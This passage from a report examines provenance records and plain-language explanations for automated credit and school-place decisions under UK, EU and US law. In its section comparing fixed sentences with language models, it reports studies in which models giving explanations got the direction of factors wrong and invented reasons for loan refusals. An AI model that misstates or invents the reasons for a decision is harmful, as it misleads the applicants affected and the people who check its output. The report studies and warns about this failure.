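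A record can also contain too little or too much detail. The loan demonstrator records the training of the model as a single activity, which hides its inner steps. At the other extreme, the seismic project accumulated about 30 million statements. Sáenz-Adán and colleagues decided against recording at the level of the operating system because that would be too low-level for their purposes. PrIMe's approach of recording as much detail as the questions require is sensible, but a lender cannot foresee every question. Recording slightly too much is safer, because a program can later summarise a detailed record but cannot restore detail that was never recorded.

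A whole trace may be missing, for instance because the logging service was down for an hour. Validating the remaining traces will not reveal this, but the lender can detect the gap by comparing the number of decision letters it sent with the number of traces it holds.

### Detecting later changes

A lender facing a complaint might be tempted to edit its records. The usual defences come from cryptography and are not specific to PROV.

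A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing `ln:rejected` to `ln:approved` in a trace would produce a completely different hash, and finding another file with the original hash is practically impossible. Someone who kept the original hash can therefore tell that the trace has changed. The hash is useless for this if it is stored in the same database as the trace, because whoever edits the trace can replace the hash too.

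Writing the same PROV statements in a different order or format changes their hash. A lender that builds its traces on request should hash the bindings and the template at the time of the decision, since the trace doesn't exist yet. It should also hash the model file, because otherwise someone could replace the file behind the name `loan:pipeline/1` without changing the trace.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a trace. The lender signs the trace with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this version. The lender cannot easily deny having produced it. But the lender still has the key, so it could later alter the trace, sign it again and give it the old date. A timestamp from an independent service makes such backdating harder.

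An append-only log is meant to accept new entries but not let anyone change or delete old ones. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. A lender that controls the whole log could still hide the change by recalculating every later hash. If the lender sends the latest hash to an outside auditor each night, the auditor can detect later changes to the entries logged up to then.

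These methods can establish that a record has not changed since a certain time, which is most useful when the lender made the record before it had any reason to lie. They do not show that the record was true when it was made. A lender that logged a software decision under an officer's number could hash, sign and store that false statement perfectly. The methods also do not show that the log is complete, because a decision that nobody logged leaves no broken link.

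### Personal data and trade secrets

The trace of loan 48 contains the plant operator's income, job title, partial postcode and credit history, as well as an officer's staff number. A longer trace could also reveal how the lender builds its models, so a leak of more complete records would do more damage.

As a precaution, the lender can keep sensitive values in a separate, protected database and put only identifiers in the trace. It can then give its staff, the applicant and a regulator access to different parts. Separate storage also helps when the lender has to delete personal data, which is difficult in a log designed to prevent deletion. The log can hold a hash of the data instead.

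The lender should add a long random value to the data before hashing them and store that value with the data. Otherwise, someone could guess an income by hashing every plausible figure until one matched. Deleting the data and the random value makes guessing impractical and leaves the log intact, although a regulator might still regard the remaining hash as personal data if it can be linked to the applicant.

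If the lender shares only part of a trace, removing a confidential step may break the path from the refusal to the credit history. *A Template-Based Graph Transformation System for the PROV Data Model* (Hussein, Sassone and Moreau) rewrites the graph to hide restricted information while keeping the graph connected. However, the rewritten graph no longer matches the signature on the original, so the applicant cannot use that signature to check it. A lender could hash each statement separately and sign the list of hashes, which would let it withhold some statements while the applicant verified the others. Any statement that the rewriting added or changed would still need a new signature, and the applicant would have to trust the lender that it was accurate.

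## Turning a provenance record into an explanation in plain language

The plant operator would learn little from the trace of loan 48, even though it contains the answers to several likely questions. The refusal is one attribute among many and takes up no more space than a six-millisecond model run. Larger traces are even less helpful. In the 2020 talk *Explanations on the Web*, Moreau gave the example of a provenance graph from an emergency-planning map project that had more than 10,000 nodes, too many to draw usefully.

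Huynh and colleagues state that the provenance of a decision is not an explanation of it. Someone has to pick out the few facts that answer a question and put them into sentences that suit the reader. Their method for doing this, Explainability-by-Design, is modelled on Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. In its three phases, experts work out which explanations an organisation needs to give, engineers build the software to generate them, and the people who will use the explanations check the results. In PLEAD's guide to the method, business analysts choose the scenario, lawyers handle the requirements and data engineers build the software.

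### Deciding what to explain

A legal duty such as giving "meaningful information about the logic involved" is too broad for a programmer to implement. In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024), someone with legal training, called a "legal engineer", works alongside the programmers and turns each duty into specific requirements, such as telling applicants which of their data mattered most. The legal engineer also classifies each requirement in nine ways.

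| Dimension | What the legal engineer records |
|---|---|
| Source | Whether the requirement comes from law, official guidance or internal policy |
| Timing | Whether the explanation comes before or after the event it explains |
| Autonomy | Whether the organisation gives it unprompted or on request |
| Trigger | The action, processing step or decision that sets it off |
| Content | The minimum information, and whether any of it is personal or confidential |
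| Scope | Whether it fits one case or every case |
| Explainability goal | What the recipient should be able to understand or do |
| Intended recipient | Someone outside the organisation, such as an applicant, or inside it, such as an auditor |
| Criticality | Whether it is mandatory or recommended |

The goal is the most useful of these, because a true sentence can still serve no purpose. Eight of the possible goals concern understanding, such as why a result was reached or whether the data is accurate. Ten concern action, such as correcting data or contesting the decision. The Article 29 Working Party suggested in its guidelines that applicants be told that a lender regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness. Tsakalakis and colleagues left this out of their samples because applicants could not check it. In a more practical sample from Moreau's talk, an applicant learns that a named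 member of staff accepted a request to change a recorded income from 50,000 to 150,000.

How much an explanation reveals depends on who receives it. In one of the samples that Tsakalakis and colleagues wrote, a bank refuses loan application 437. The applicant sees the reason, negative credit history, and a list of three late payments. Bank staff see that the score was 715 and the threshold 750, and that 715 could have justified a loan of up to £10,000, which the bank rejected because the amount fell outside a permitted difference of 20 per cent. All of this would have been useful to the applicant, and the software could have provided it. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge the tension between what applicants need and what lenders want to disclose, and the industry partners approved the samples.

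The school samples give fuller reasons. Chris's parents want a place for him at Bassett Green Primary, which gives its last places to the children living closest. The letter tells them that Chris ranked 33rd by distance and that the last place went to the child ranked 18th. This is nearly a complete reason, because the school's ranking rules are short enough to print. The team could not explain a credit score in the same way, because its traces did not record how heavily the scoring model weighted each item.

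### From a requirement to a sentence

Each requirement states the minimum an explanation must contain and gives example wording. In PLEAD's credit card scenario, requirement cs-1b comes from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It requires that the applicant be told that software made the decision and what the main data points were. The example wording begins "We made this decision with an automated scoring system" and then mentions the application form and the credit agency's score. Another sentence can list the records behind that score.

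To build that sentence, a data engineer first finds the records in a sample trace. The following trace is invented:

```
entity(ex:decision/7, [prov:type='pl:Decision'])
entity(ex:records/21, [prov:type='cs:CreditRecord',
       prov:type='cs:LatePayment'])
entity(ex:records/22, [prov:type='cs:CreditRecord',
       prov:type='cs:MissedPayment'])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:decision/7, ex:score/7)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:score/7, ex:report/7)
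wasDerivedFrom(ex:report/7, ex:records/21)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:report/7, ex:records/22)
```

No single line connects the decision to the late payment. The connection runs through the score and the credit report, so the query has to follow three derivations in a row. PROV's own derivations do not chain, so Huynh and colleagues added a relation called `WasDerivedFromStar` to their query language, which matches any path of derivations. Here is their query without its opening lines and with comments added:

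```
-- start from an entity, to be called "decision"
select * from decision a prov:Entity
-- follow any number of derivations back from it
from derivation a provext:WasDerivedFromStar
  join decision.id = derivation.generatedEntity
-- call whatever is at the far end "record"
from record a prov:Entity
  join derivation.usedEntity = record.id
-- keep only results with the right labels
where decision[prov:type] >= 'pl:Decision'
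and record[prov:type] >= 'cs:CreditRecord'
-- put all the records for one decision in a list
group by decision aggregate record with Seq
```

For the invented trace, the query returns decision 7 with a list of two records. The query language resembles SQL, which most databases use. Huynh and colleagues created it because existing graph query languages suited PROV poorly. SPARQL, the standard query language for linked data, can follow a path but returns only its two ends, so it loses details recorded along the way, such as times. Cypher can return the whole path, but there is no agreed way to store PROV data for it.

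The engineer then writes a sentence plan (no relation to PROV's plans), which sets out the grammar of the sentence and leaves variables where the facts go. Without its JSON punctuation, the plan for this sentence comes to roughly this:

```
clause
  verb:    impact (past tense, passive)
  object:  credit_score, after ##borrower-possessive
  by:      for each item in "record":
             a phrase for its type, from the dictionary
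             its identifier
           joined with "and"
```

The query supplies `record`. The value of `##borrower-possessive` depends on the audience. A dictionary shared by all the plans contains one profile for the borrower, which turns it into "your", and another for bank staff, which turns it into "their". SimpleNLG, an open-source program that handles grammar, then writes the sentence. For the borrower, it would be something like this:

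> Your credit score was impacted by a late payment (records/21) and a missed payment (records/22).

The identifiers can be links, so the applicant can open and check each record. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant knows which record to dispute.

In one example from Huynh and colleagues, the sentence lists the applicant's salary next to a late payment without indicating whether the salary helped or hurt. The words "credit score" are also fixed text, because the query starts from the decision and never looks for a score. If a bank consulted a record directly without using it in the score, the applicant would still read that it had affected the score. An engineer could fix this by starting the query from the score, but that would not settle whether a chain of derivations justifies the word "impacted".

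### What the explanations cost to build

Huynh and colleagues measured the engineering work for both of PLEAD's scenarios. Anyone can try the scenarios in King's College London's online demonstrator, *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*.

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
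| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The paper's text lists five school queries and its table lists four, but either way several sentence plans shared a query. The school figures are a better estimate of the effort future scenarios would take, because during part of the credit card work the engineers were still building the software that runs the queries and plans. For the school scenario, they could also copy the audience profiles, changing "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school".

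Huynh and colleagues estimated the working time afterwards. They took the period between the first and last changes in their version-control system and multiplied it by the share of working time that each of three engineers gave to the project, which was 50, 25 and 5 per cent. A small error in those shares would matter on a job of 3.2 days. The three engineers also co-wrote the paper and knew the method very well. Huynh and colleagues consider two hours an upper limit because they had no graphical tools, but a team new to PROV could easily take longer.

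The estimate also omits a lot of work that a real bank would have to do. Both decision pipelines were simulations because the partners could not share personal data, so nobody had to connect the software to a working system. The figures also exclude legal analysis and validation. The team revised earlier engineering work 13 times, and seven of those revisions involved two engineers. An AI coding model could probably now draft most of the queries and plans, so the legal analysis would make up a larger share of the work.

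### Who has tested the explanations

In the validation phase, the team ran focus groups and interviews with eight people at the credit agency and four in a school admissions team. Huynh and colleagues report that the participants were overwhelmingly positive about how useful the explanations were. According to Tsakalakis and colleagues, everyone in the focus groups thought the explanations went further than their organisation's existing practice, because they were more detailed or better suited to the recipient.

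This is encouraging, but all twelve participants were staff who produced explanations or answered customers' questions, so they already knew what a credit report was and how the decisions worked. None took part as an applicant whom a bank had just refused a card. Their existing practice may also have been easy to improve on. Tsakalakis and colleagues accept that the explanations still need a comprehensive evaluation.

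No published study seems to have tested explanations generated from PROV on the people affected by a decision, but studies that tested other kinds of explanation on the public can help in designing one. Asking people whether they understand is not enough, because they may mean different things by it. Participants in *Information That Matters* (2024) rated their understanding of an algorithmic system before and after receiving explanations. The ratings were high overall, but people had different ideas of what high understanding meant. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) used a better measure, asking 103 online participants factual questions about a bank's credit approval system. One group was free to search the web for the answers, and many of them did so and scored well. This suggests that researchers should compare an explanation with what people could find out for themselves.

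Perceived fairness is another measure, but a persuasive explanation could make a mistaken loan refusal seem fair. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) uses it, along with trust and understandability, to compare ways of explaining loan decisions.

People with something at stake are also hard to recruit. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) examined an algorithm for public employment services with 30 participants, five of whom were looking for work. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) used hypothetical decisions and lists this as a limitation because participants faced no consequences and could not appeal.

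A good way to test PLEAD's sentences might be to plant an error in some volunteers' records and count how many of those volunteers notice it and ask for a correction. That would measure whether people can use the explanations to contest a decision, which is the CJEU's standard.

### Fixed sentences or language models

Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading, and generative models sometimes produce false or biased statements. Tsakalakis and colleagues avoided generative AI for much the same reason. Language models have improved a great deal since PLEAD began, so the argument is worth rechecking.

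Fixed sentences have problems too, because they answer only the questions that somebody foresaw and are no more accurate than the data that go into them. In the samples for loan 437, record 70553 is a late payment in the applicant's version and a missed payment in the staff version. The letter to Chris's parents lists 185 children admitted to Bassett Green under its five criteria, although the school had only 175 places. The team refined these samples by hand with its partners, so the software may not have caused these errors, but it would have printed them if they had been in the trace.

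Language models could write the queries for unforeseen questions. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets scientists type questions about a computation while it runs. The model sees the names of the data fields and a few example values, and writes a query that ordinary software runs on the provenance record. (*PROV-AGENT* (2025) includes a similar chat window for a manufacturing process.) On 20 test questions, the best models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, averaged up to 0.97 out of 1, although GPT and Claude were also the judges. Models made more mistakes on questions about how steps and data connect, and the credit card query is of that type.

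The scientists then tried the system on a real chemistry calculation, and two of its ten answers were wrong. When someone asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, it also counted the atoms in all the fragments and answered 81 instead of 9. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer such errors. Souza and colleagues also show the code behind each answer, which helps scientists who can read it but would not help most loan applicants.

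*SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that came first of eight at turning plain-language questions into SPARQL and now serves users of bioinformatics databases. However, *GraphRAGProv* (2026) notes that a query's result answers the query as written, "not necessarily what the user asked". An applicant who types "Why did you refuse me?" might receive a correct list of the records behind the decision and mistake it for the reason.

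Letting a language model write the explanation is riskier. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about a machine-learning result, with provenance included in its prompt. Its average scores for correctness and fidelity ranged from 4.2 to 5 out of 5, depending on the type of user. But language models both simulated the users and gave the scores, so the results are weak evidence about real conversations.

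The more worrying evidence comes from a related task, in which a language model is given a list of how much each input raised or lowered a person's estimated risk and describes it in words. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked one such text about an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The generated text described the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture as increasing the risk, when the figures showed that all three had reduced it. It also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This was a single case with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often better models fail.

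*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) covers several newer models and four datasets, one on credit. The more expensive models were more faithful to the figures, and nearly every text stated the predicted probability correctly. In 86 per cent of the cases where a model got the direction of a factor wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. Sometimes nothing in the prompt seemed to support that decision, and the model invented a reason.

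This mistake would be easy to make with loan 48, because its trace contains no reasons for the officer's refusal. From a fixed sentence, the applicant would learn only that the officer had reviewed the file and refused, and could see that the reason was missing. A language model might instead attribute the refusal to the size of the loan, which the officer may never have considered. A US lender that sent this explanation would be giving a false principal reason.

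Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that a text mentions only the factors supplied, gets the direction of their effect right and includes the most important one, and using a fixed template if it fails. A lender could similarly check that every record and member of staff in a letter appears in the query results. The lender should not rely on the model to identify its own sources. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the passages a model names as the basis for its answer are often the wrong ones. These checks work better on names and numbers than on reasons, because if the trace contains no reasons, the software has nothing to compare an invented reason with.

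Fixed sentences are therefore still the safer choice for legally required letters, mainly because a lawyer can approve each sentence once and the lender can send it thousands of times. A language model could draft those sentences for the lawyer. It could also answer follow-up questions from staff, as long as they can see the query and know enough to tell when the model has answered a different question from the one they asked.

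## How far provenance records satisfy the legal requirements

The thirteen categories of question from the ICO workshops on the loan example are almost a checklist for testing provenance records against the law. The team based the questions on people's rights under the GDPR and other UK law, such as the Equality Act 2010.

### The thirteen categories

The first eight categories in the table concern the individual applicant, and the last five concern the lender as an institution. In their paper, Huynh and colleagues give the legal reasoning only for the automation category and leave the rest to a technical report. The other twelve legal links below are therefore inferences from the wording of the laws.

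| Category | Typical question | Legal demand | In the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Did software alone make the decision? | Shows whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies | Yes |
| Data inclusion | What types of data did you use? | Right of access (GDPR Article 15) | Yes |
| Data exclusion | Which data did you ignore? | GDPR principle of using no more data than necessary | Yes |
| Data source | Where did you get my data? | GDPR Articles 14 and 15; US duty to name the credit agency | Yes |
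| Data accuracy | Are the data correct? | GDPR accuracy principle and right to correction | Yes |
| Data currency | Are the data up to date? | GDPR accuracy principle | Yes |
| Profile-related fairness | Did you treat similar people the same way? | GDPR fairness principle | No |
| Discrimination-related fairness | Did you reject me because of my gender? | Equality Act 2010 | No |
| Performance | Is the pipeline accurate enough? | GDPR fairness and accountability principles | Yes |
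| Responsibility | Who chose the data? | GDPR accountability principle | Yes |
| Process | How did you choose the threshold? | GDPR accountability principle | No |
| Systemic discrimination or bias | Has anyone reviewed past loans for equality? | Equality Act 2010 | No |
| Ongoing monitoring | When did you last recheck the pipeline? | GDPR accountability principle | No |

Huynh and colleagues left out the three categories on fairness and bias because people do not agree on how to define these terms. For example, a lender could approve the same share of men and women, or the same share of the men and women who would repay, but these rules can conflict. Even with an agreed definition, the lender would have to compare many applicants' traces and know each applicant's gender, which it may never have asked for. The process and monitoring categories depend on meetings and reviews that the demonstrator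 could not record.

Some of the answers the demonstrator does give address only part of the question. When the question is about data accuracy, for example, a trace can show who supplied a credit history and when, but not whether the history is correct.

The application for loan 48 contains a job title and part of a postcode, neither of which is among the features that the model received. The lender can therefore say that the model did not use them directly, but it cannot say that they played no part in the refusal, because officer 112 had the whole application. Excluding one item also does not exclude others closely related to it. The ICO tells organisations that leave out a feature to leave out its proxies too, and its advice on past discrimination gives postcodes as a possible proxy.

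Of the typical questions, only the one about gender concerns why the lender refused the loan, and the demonstrator does not answer it.

### Verdicts on the twelve requirements

The assessments below assume that a lender records traces as detailed as the one for loan 48 and adds the thresholds. For laws limited to solely automated decisions, the test case is an invented applicant whom the software rejected because the model estimated a 60 per cent chance of a charge-off. The assessments are interpretations of the laws, not rulings by a court or regulator.

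| | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell people in advance about automated decisions and their logic | Not met |
| 2 | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Partly met |
| 3 | Show which of the person's data the controller used | Met by the trace |
| 4 | Explain concisely and in plain language | Met once turned into prose |
| 5 | Make the explanation fit what happened in this case | Met by the trace |
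| 6 | Let the person contest the decision and obtain human intervention | Partly met |
| 7 | Give protected information to a regulator or court | Partly met |
| 8 | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Role met once turned into prose; main elements partly met |
| 9 | Give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Not met |
| 10 | Name the credit agency; disclose the score and its key factors | Agency and score met once turned into prose; key factors not met |
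| 11 | Explain how the technology produced its output and how the business used it | Use met once turned into prose; production partly met |
| 12 | Keep the evidence | Met by the trace |

**Data and their sources.** Traces are most useful for questions about data. The trace of loan 48 identifies the three inputs and who supplied each one, so the lender can give the applicant copies, name the credit agency and disclose the FICO score. The trace does not include the key factors that lowered the score, so the lender would have to obtain them and record them with the score.

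**What happened in this case.** A trace is also good evidence that an explanation fits the case, because the software recorded each step as it ran. In the Austrian case, CK received a score that seemed to contradict the decision to refuse her. With a trace of each assessment, Dun & Bradstreet could have checked whether the assessments used different data or different versions of its scoring software.

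**The procedure applied.** The applicant the software rejected could learn which documents the lender used, that the model estimated 60 per cent, and that the lender automatically rejects anything above 50. That covers most of the procedure but not how the model arrived at 60. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), gives an example of what a loan applicant might need to know: which data the system processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A trace like this one contains all of these except the risk factors.

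Provenance records would better satisfy the legal requirements for decisions about school places, because a trace can include the ranking rules in full. California's rules also require an explanation of how the technology produced its output, and a lender would have the same difficulty providing one. It is much easier to explain how the business used the output.

**The reasons for a refusal.** From the trace of loan 48, a lender could write the plant operator this letter:

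> We considered your application, your credit history and your FICO score. Our software estimated a 35.4 per cent risk that we would have to write off the loan, and recommended approval. A loan officer reviewed your application and refused it.

Every sentence in the letter is accurate according to the trace, and the letter explains the software's role well, which is half of what Article 86 of the AI Act requires. But it would fail under Regulation B because it gives no reason for the refusal. American law requires the principal factors from both stages, and the trace contains neither the factors behind the 35.4 per cent nor the officer's grounds.

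The officer's grounds are the easier gap to fill because the lender can require officers to record them. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO already expects organisations to log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI system. The factors behind the estimate have to come from a separate analysis of the model. It is uncertain whether the letter also covers the "main elements" of the decision under Article 86, but it is hard to see how it could without the officer's grounds.

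PROV records what happened, so a trace does not show how different data would have affected the decision, for example if the applicant had asked for $25,000 instead of $35,000. When the rule is simple, someone can work this out by hand. Chris's parents, for instance, can see that he would have needed to rank 18th or better by distance. For a trained model, the lender would have to run it again with different figures.

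The right to contest a decision is therefore only partly met. An applicant can use the trace to challenge a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but would find it hard to challenge the weight the model gave to a real one. The lender also has to provide a person who can reconsider the decision. A record cannot replace that person, but it can show whether the decision was reconsidered. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* requires organisations to record whether a person asked for human intervention or contested an AI system's decision, and whether the organisation changed the decision as a result. PLEAD's vocabulary has labels for some of these later steps, including requests, corrections and deletions.

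A lender must give people notice when it collects their data. A provenance trace of the decision cannot supply that notice, because the decision has not happened yet, but it can help prove that the lender gave it. *The dual function of explanations*, by Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues on the PLEAD team, suggests recording when a particular version of the notice appeared on the website and when the applicant saw it. Software can record that the page was on the screen, but not that the applicant read it.

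If the lender claims trade secrecy, the regulator can use a trace to identify exactly which version of the model to ask for. The secret is usually in the model, so the lender would have to hand over the model or its formula separately.

The main storage requirement is to keep traces long enough. A lender that deleted them after the six months the AI Act requires could lack evidence that Regulation B requires it to keep for 25 months. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lender should record which retention rule applies to each item. Because the AI Act's logs should help to identify risks, the lender should record crashed runs as well as completed decisions.

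### Whether the officer's review was meaningful

The trace of loan 48 shows that an officer reviewed the application, but the legal test in Europe and the UK is whether the review was meaningful. If it was not, the decision counts as solely automated and the stricter rules apply.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
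- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The ICO expects this in every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and organisations should record how the person was involved.

Loan 48 is easier than most cases because officer 112 went against the software. The trace shows that the review came before the final decision, and the refusal is good evidence that the officer had the authority to change the outcome. A link to the officer's training record would help with the fourth criterion. The fifth is harder to show because a `used` line does not record how carefully the officer read a document.

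Suppose the officer had agreed with the software and approved the loan. Apart from the result, the trace could look the same, with the same four documents, the same officer and the same `pl:HumanLedActivity` label, whether the officer had spent half an hour on the file or clicked "approve" without opening it. Start and end times would help to distinguish these cases, although an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

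Even a careful review might not be enough, because the ICO's guidance on individual rights says that reviewers should consider additional factors. The guidance, which refers to the law before the 2025 reform, warns that a review may not be sufficiently meaningful if reviewers can use only the data that the AI system used. Officer 112 used the same three sources as the model, plus the model's recommendation. The application contained a few details that the model never received, such as the job title, but the trace shows no phone call to the applicant or other new information. The five criteria in the 2026 draft do not mention additional factors, so a lender could argue more easily under them that the review was meaningful.

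A lender could use PROV traces from many decisions to calculate how often officers depart from the software's recommendation. The ICO's guidance on individual rights describes analysing how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may effectively be solely automated. Calculating the rate from PROV traces is an inference from that guidance, as are the cautions that follow.

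The first problem is what to compare the override rate with. In the loan example, officers see only applications with an estimated risk between 20 and 50 per cent. If the software recommends approval whenever the risk is below 50 per cent, as it seems to, it recommends approval for every application they see. The override rate is then the share of these applications that officers refuse. If the model is accurate, an officer who never refuses one would be approving a group of loans of which between 20 and 50 per cent will go bad. That might be a deliberate lending policy, but the lender should be able to explain it.

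A small batch may also contain no overrides by chance. An officer who independently overrides one recommendation in 20, on average, has about a 36 per cent chance of overriding none in a batch of 20 and about a 5 per cent chance of overriding none in a batch of 60. A lender should therefore not accuse an officer of rubber-stamping on the basis of one small batch without overrides.

A high rate does not prove careful review either, since an officer could refuse people at random or out of prejudice. An average can also hide differences between groups of applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes, in its findings on automated recruitment, a manager who rubber-stamped the rejection of candidates the software had rated "red", while some "amber" candidates might get a review. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager had clicked to confirm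 them. A lender should calculate a separate rate for each band of risk, because an overall rate could make such a process look sound.

Override rates are most useful for finding officers or groups of cases that need a closer look. They cannot show whether a particular applicant received a meaningful review. To show that, the lender needs a record of what the officer considered and concluded, even when the officer agreed with the software. If officers recorded reasons only for overrides, the log would miss the cases where rubber-stamping is most likely.

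The ICO's audit toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. A lender could add some obviously wrong recommendations to officers' work and count how many they catch, as long as it kept the errors from reaching real applicants. The toolkit also calls for manageable caseloads. Traces can help to check these by showing, for example, that an officer completed 200 reviews in an eight-hour day, an average of less than two and a half minutes each.

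### Records that serve the lender and the applicant

Explanations can help organisations as well as applicants. Tsakalakis and colleagues argue that explanations have a "dual function" as detective controls, the auditors' term for checks that discover problems while a process is running. An explanation is an external control when it helps applicants notice a breach of their rights and respond, and an internal control when it helps the organisation's staff find problems before anyone complains.

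One example is a letter refusing a loan because a credit score of 350 makes the risk too high. The applicant might want to know whether the score was the only reason and whether a person reviewed the application. An auditor might ask how the score was calculated and what share of similar applications the bank rejects. A regulator might ask whether the human review was meaningful and whether the applicant had a chance to contest the decision. The same provenance traces could help answer many of these questions.

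The internal use has its own legal basis. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with its principles, and to build data protection into their systems from the start. These duties do not depend on a request from an applicant or on whether the decision was solely automated, so they also cover loan 48. Tsakalakis and colleagues point out that software can generate explanations before a decision takes effect. For instance, it could warn officer 112 that a credit history was eight months old in time to order a new one.

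Finding faults is a good reason for a lender to keep traces, and perhaps a better one than the fear of complaints, because a lender that uses its traces this way has an interest in making them accurate. Tsakalakis and colleagues accept that computer-generated explanations have mainly covered how an organisation reached a decision, and that documenting why in a meaningful way has been harder.

The argument is less convincing for the applicant, because the lender writes the record, designs the templates, chooses the labels and decides which facts reach the applicant. Suppose the lender also bought data on the plant operator's shopping and left it out of the trace. The explanation would list three sources, all of them real, and nothing in it would suggest a fourth. The applicant can use an explanation to detect only the problems that the lender's record reveals.

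The two functions can also conflict. A detailed record of careless reviews would help a compliance team retrain officers, but it would also help an applicant sue. A lender that expects regulators or courts to demand its traces may decide to record less. It could hide careless reviews without falsifying anything, by leaving out their start and end times.

Hashes and signatures do not solve this, since they protect whatever the lender chose to write. Comparing the trace with records the lender does not control would be more useful. A credit agency's log, for example, could confirm when the lender requested the file. A regulator could also specify the minimum contents of a trace, so that a missing threshold or review time would itself be a breach. The AI Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring.

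### How the ICO has received the approach

The ICO has recommended provenance records but has not required them. Its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute has a passage on PROV and links to the loan demonstrator, and an annexe by the ICO lists *PROV-DM* and the loan project's 2019 report as further reading. The passage was still there in July 2026. At that time, *About this guidance*, the introduction to the ICO's separate guidance on AI and data protection, still recommended reading the two sets of guidance together.

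This support is useful but limited. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice. The ICO's staff also helped to develop the loan scenario, as the PLEAD Project acknowledges on the demonstrator's website, so the ICO was not an outside judge of the approach. A regulator uninvolved in the work might have asked harder questions about whether applicants understood the results.

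Under the ICO's 2026 draft on safeguards, organisations should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points behind a decision, or of the factors considered at those points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not prefer them. Such an audit trail is very similar to a provenance trace, although the draft does not mention PROV. PROV with DecPROV's terms for options would be well suited to recording this information, but an ordinary database log with the same contents might be too.

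The ICO says the draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the ICO's questions about AI agents covered six themes, including logging. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

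What the code requires an audit trail to contain matters more for applicants than whether it names PROV, because a lender can leave an officer's reasons out of a PROV record as easily as out of any other log.

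## Why a provenance record is not a causal account

A lender can ask officer 112 why loan 48 was refused, but it cannot question the model about its estimate of 35.4 per cent. It may instead look for an explanation in the trace, which links the refusal back to everything that went into it. Those links would explain the estimate only if they showed causes, and the two main provenance standards differ on whether they do.

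### From causal dependency to influence

The links in the Open Provenance Model (OPM), PROV's predecessor, are meant to be causal, but only in a weak sense. In the specification by Moreau and colleagues, a process "used" an artifact if it needed that artifact to finish, and one artifact derives from another if the other had to exist first.

A link of this kind can carry very little information. *The Foundations of the Open Provenance Model* (Moreau, Kwasnikowska and Van den Bussche, 2009) gives two accounts of the same cake. According to the waiter, the baker made it with two eggs, but according to the baker, one egg went into the cake and the other into a frying pan. A program can still infer from the baker's account that the cake derives from the two eggs, because the cake derives from one egg and that egg came from the pair. A reader who used this inference to work out what was in the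 cake would count two eggs instead of one.

PROV dropped the word "causal". Moreau and Missier define influence as the "capacity" of one thing to have an effect on another through usage, derivation or another PROV relation. One thing can have this capacity without actually affecting the other.

Neither standard requires a record to show how each step turned its inputs into its outputs. Without that information, nobody can work out from the record what would have happened if an applicant's income had been higher.

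### The cake as a causal model

In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) tested the OPM's use of the word "causal" against a theory of causation from artificial intelligence, developed mainly by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The theory uses a structural causal model, M = (U, V, F), to describe a situation. U is a set of exogenous variables, which represent outside factors that the model does not explain. V is a set of endogenous variables, and F contains a function for each of them that calculates its value from the other variables in U and V.

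Cheney's example is a cake, with 1 for present or successful and 0 for absent or failed:

```
Mix    := (Water AND Sugar AND Eggs AND Flour AND Butter) XOR U1
Batter := Mix XOR U2
Bake   := (Batter AND Pan) XOR U3
Cake   := Bake XOR U4
```

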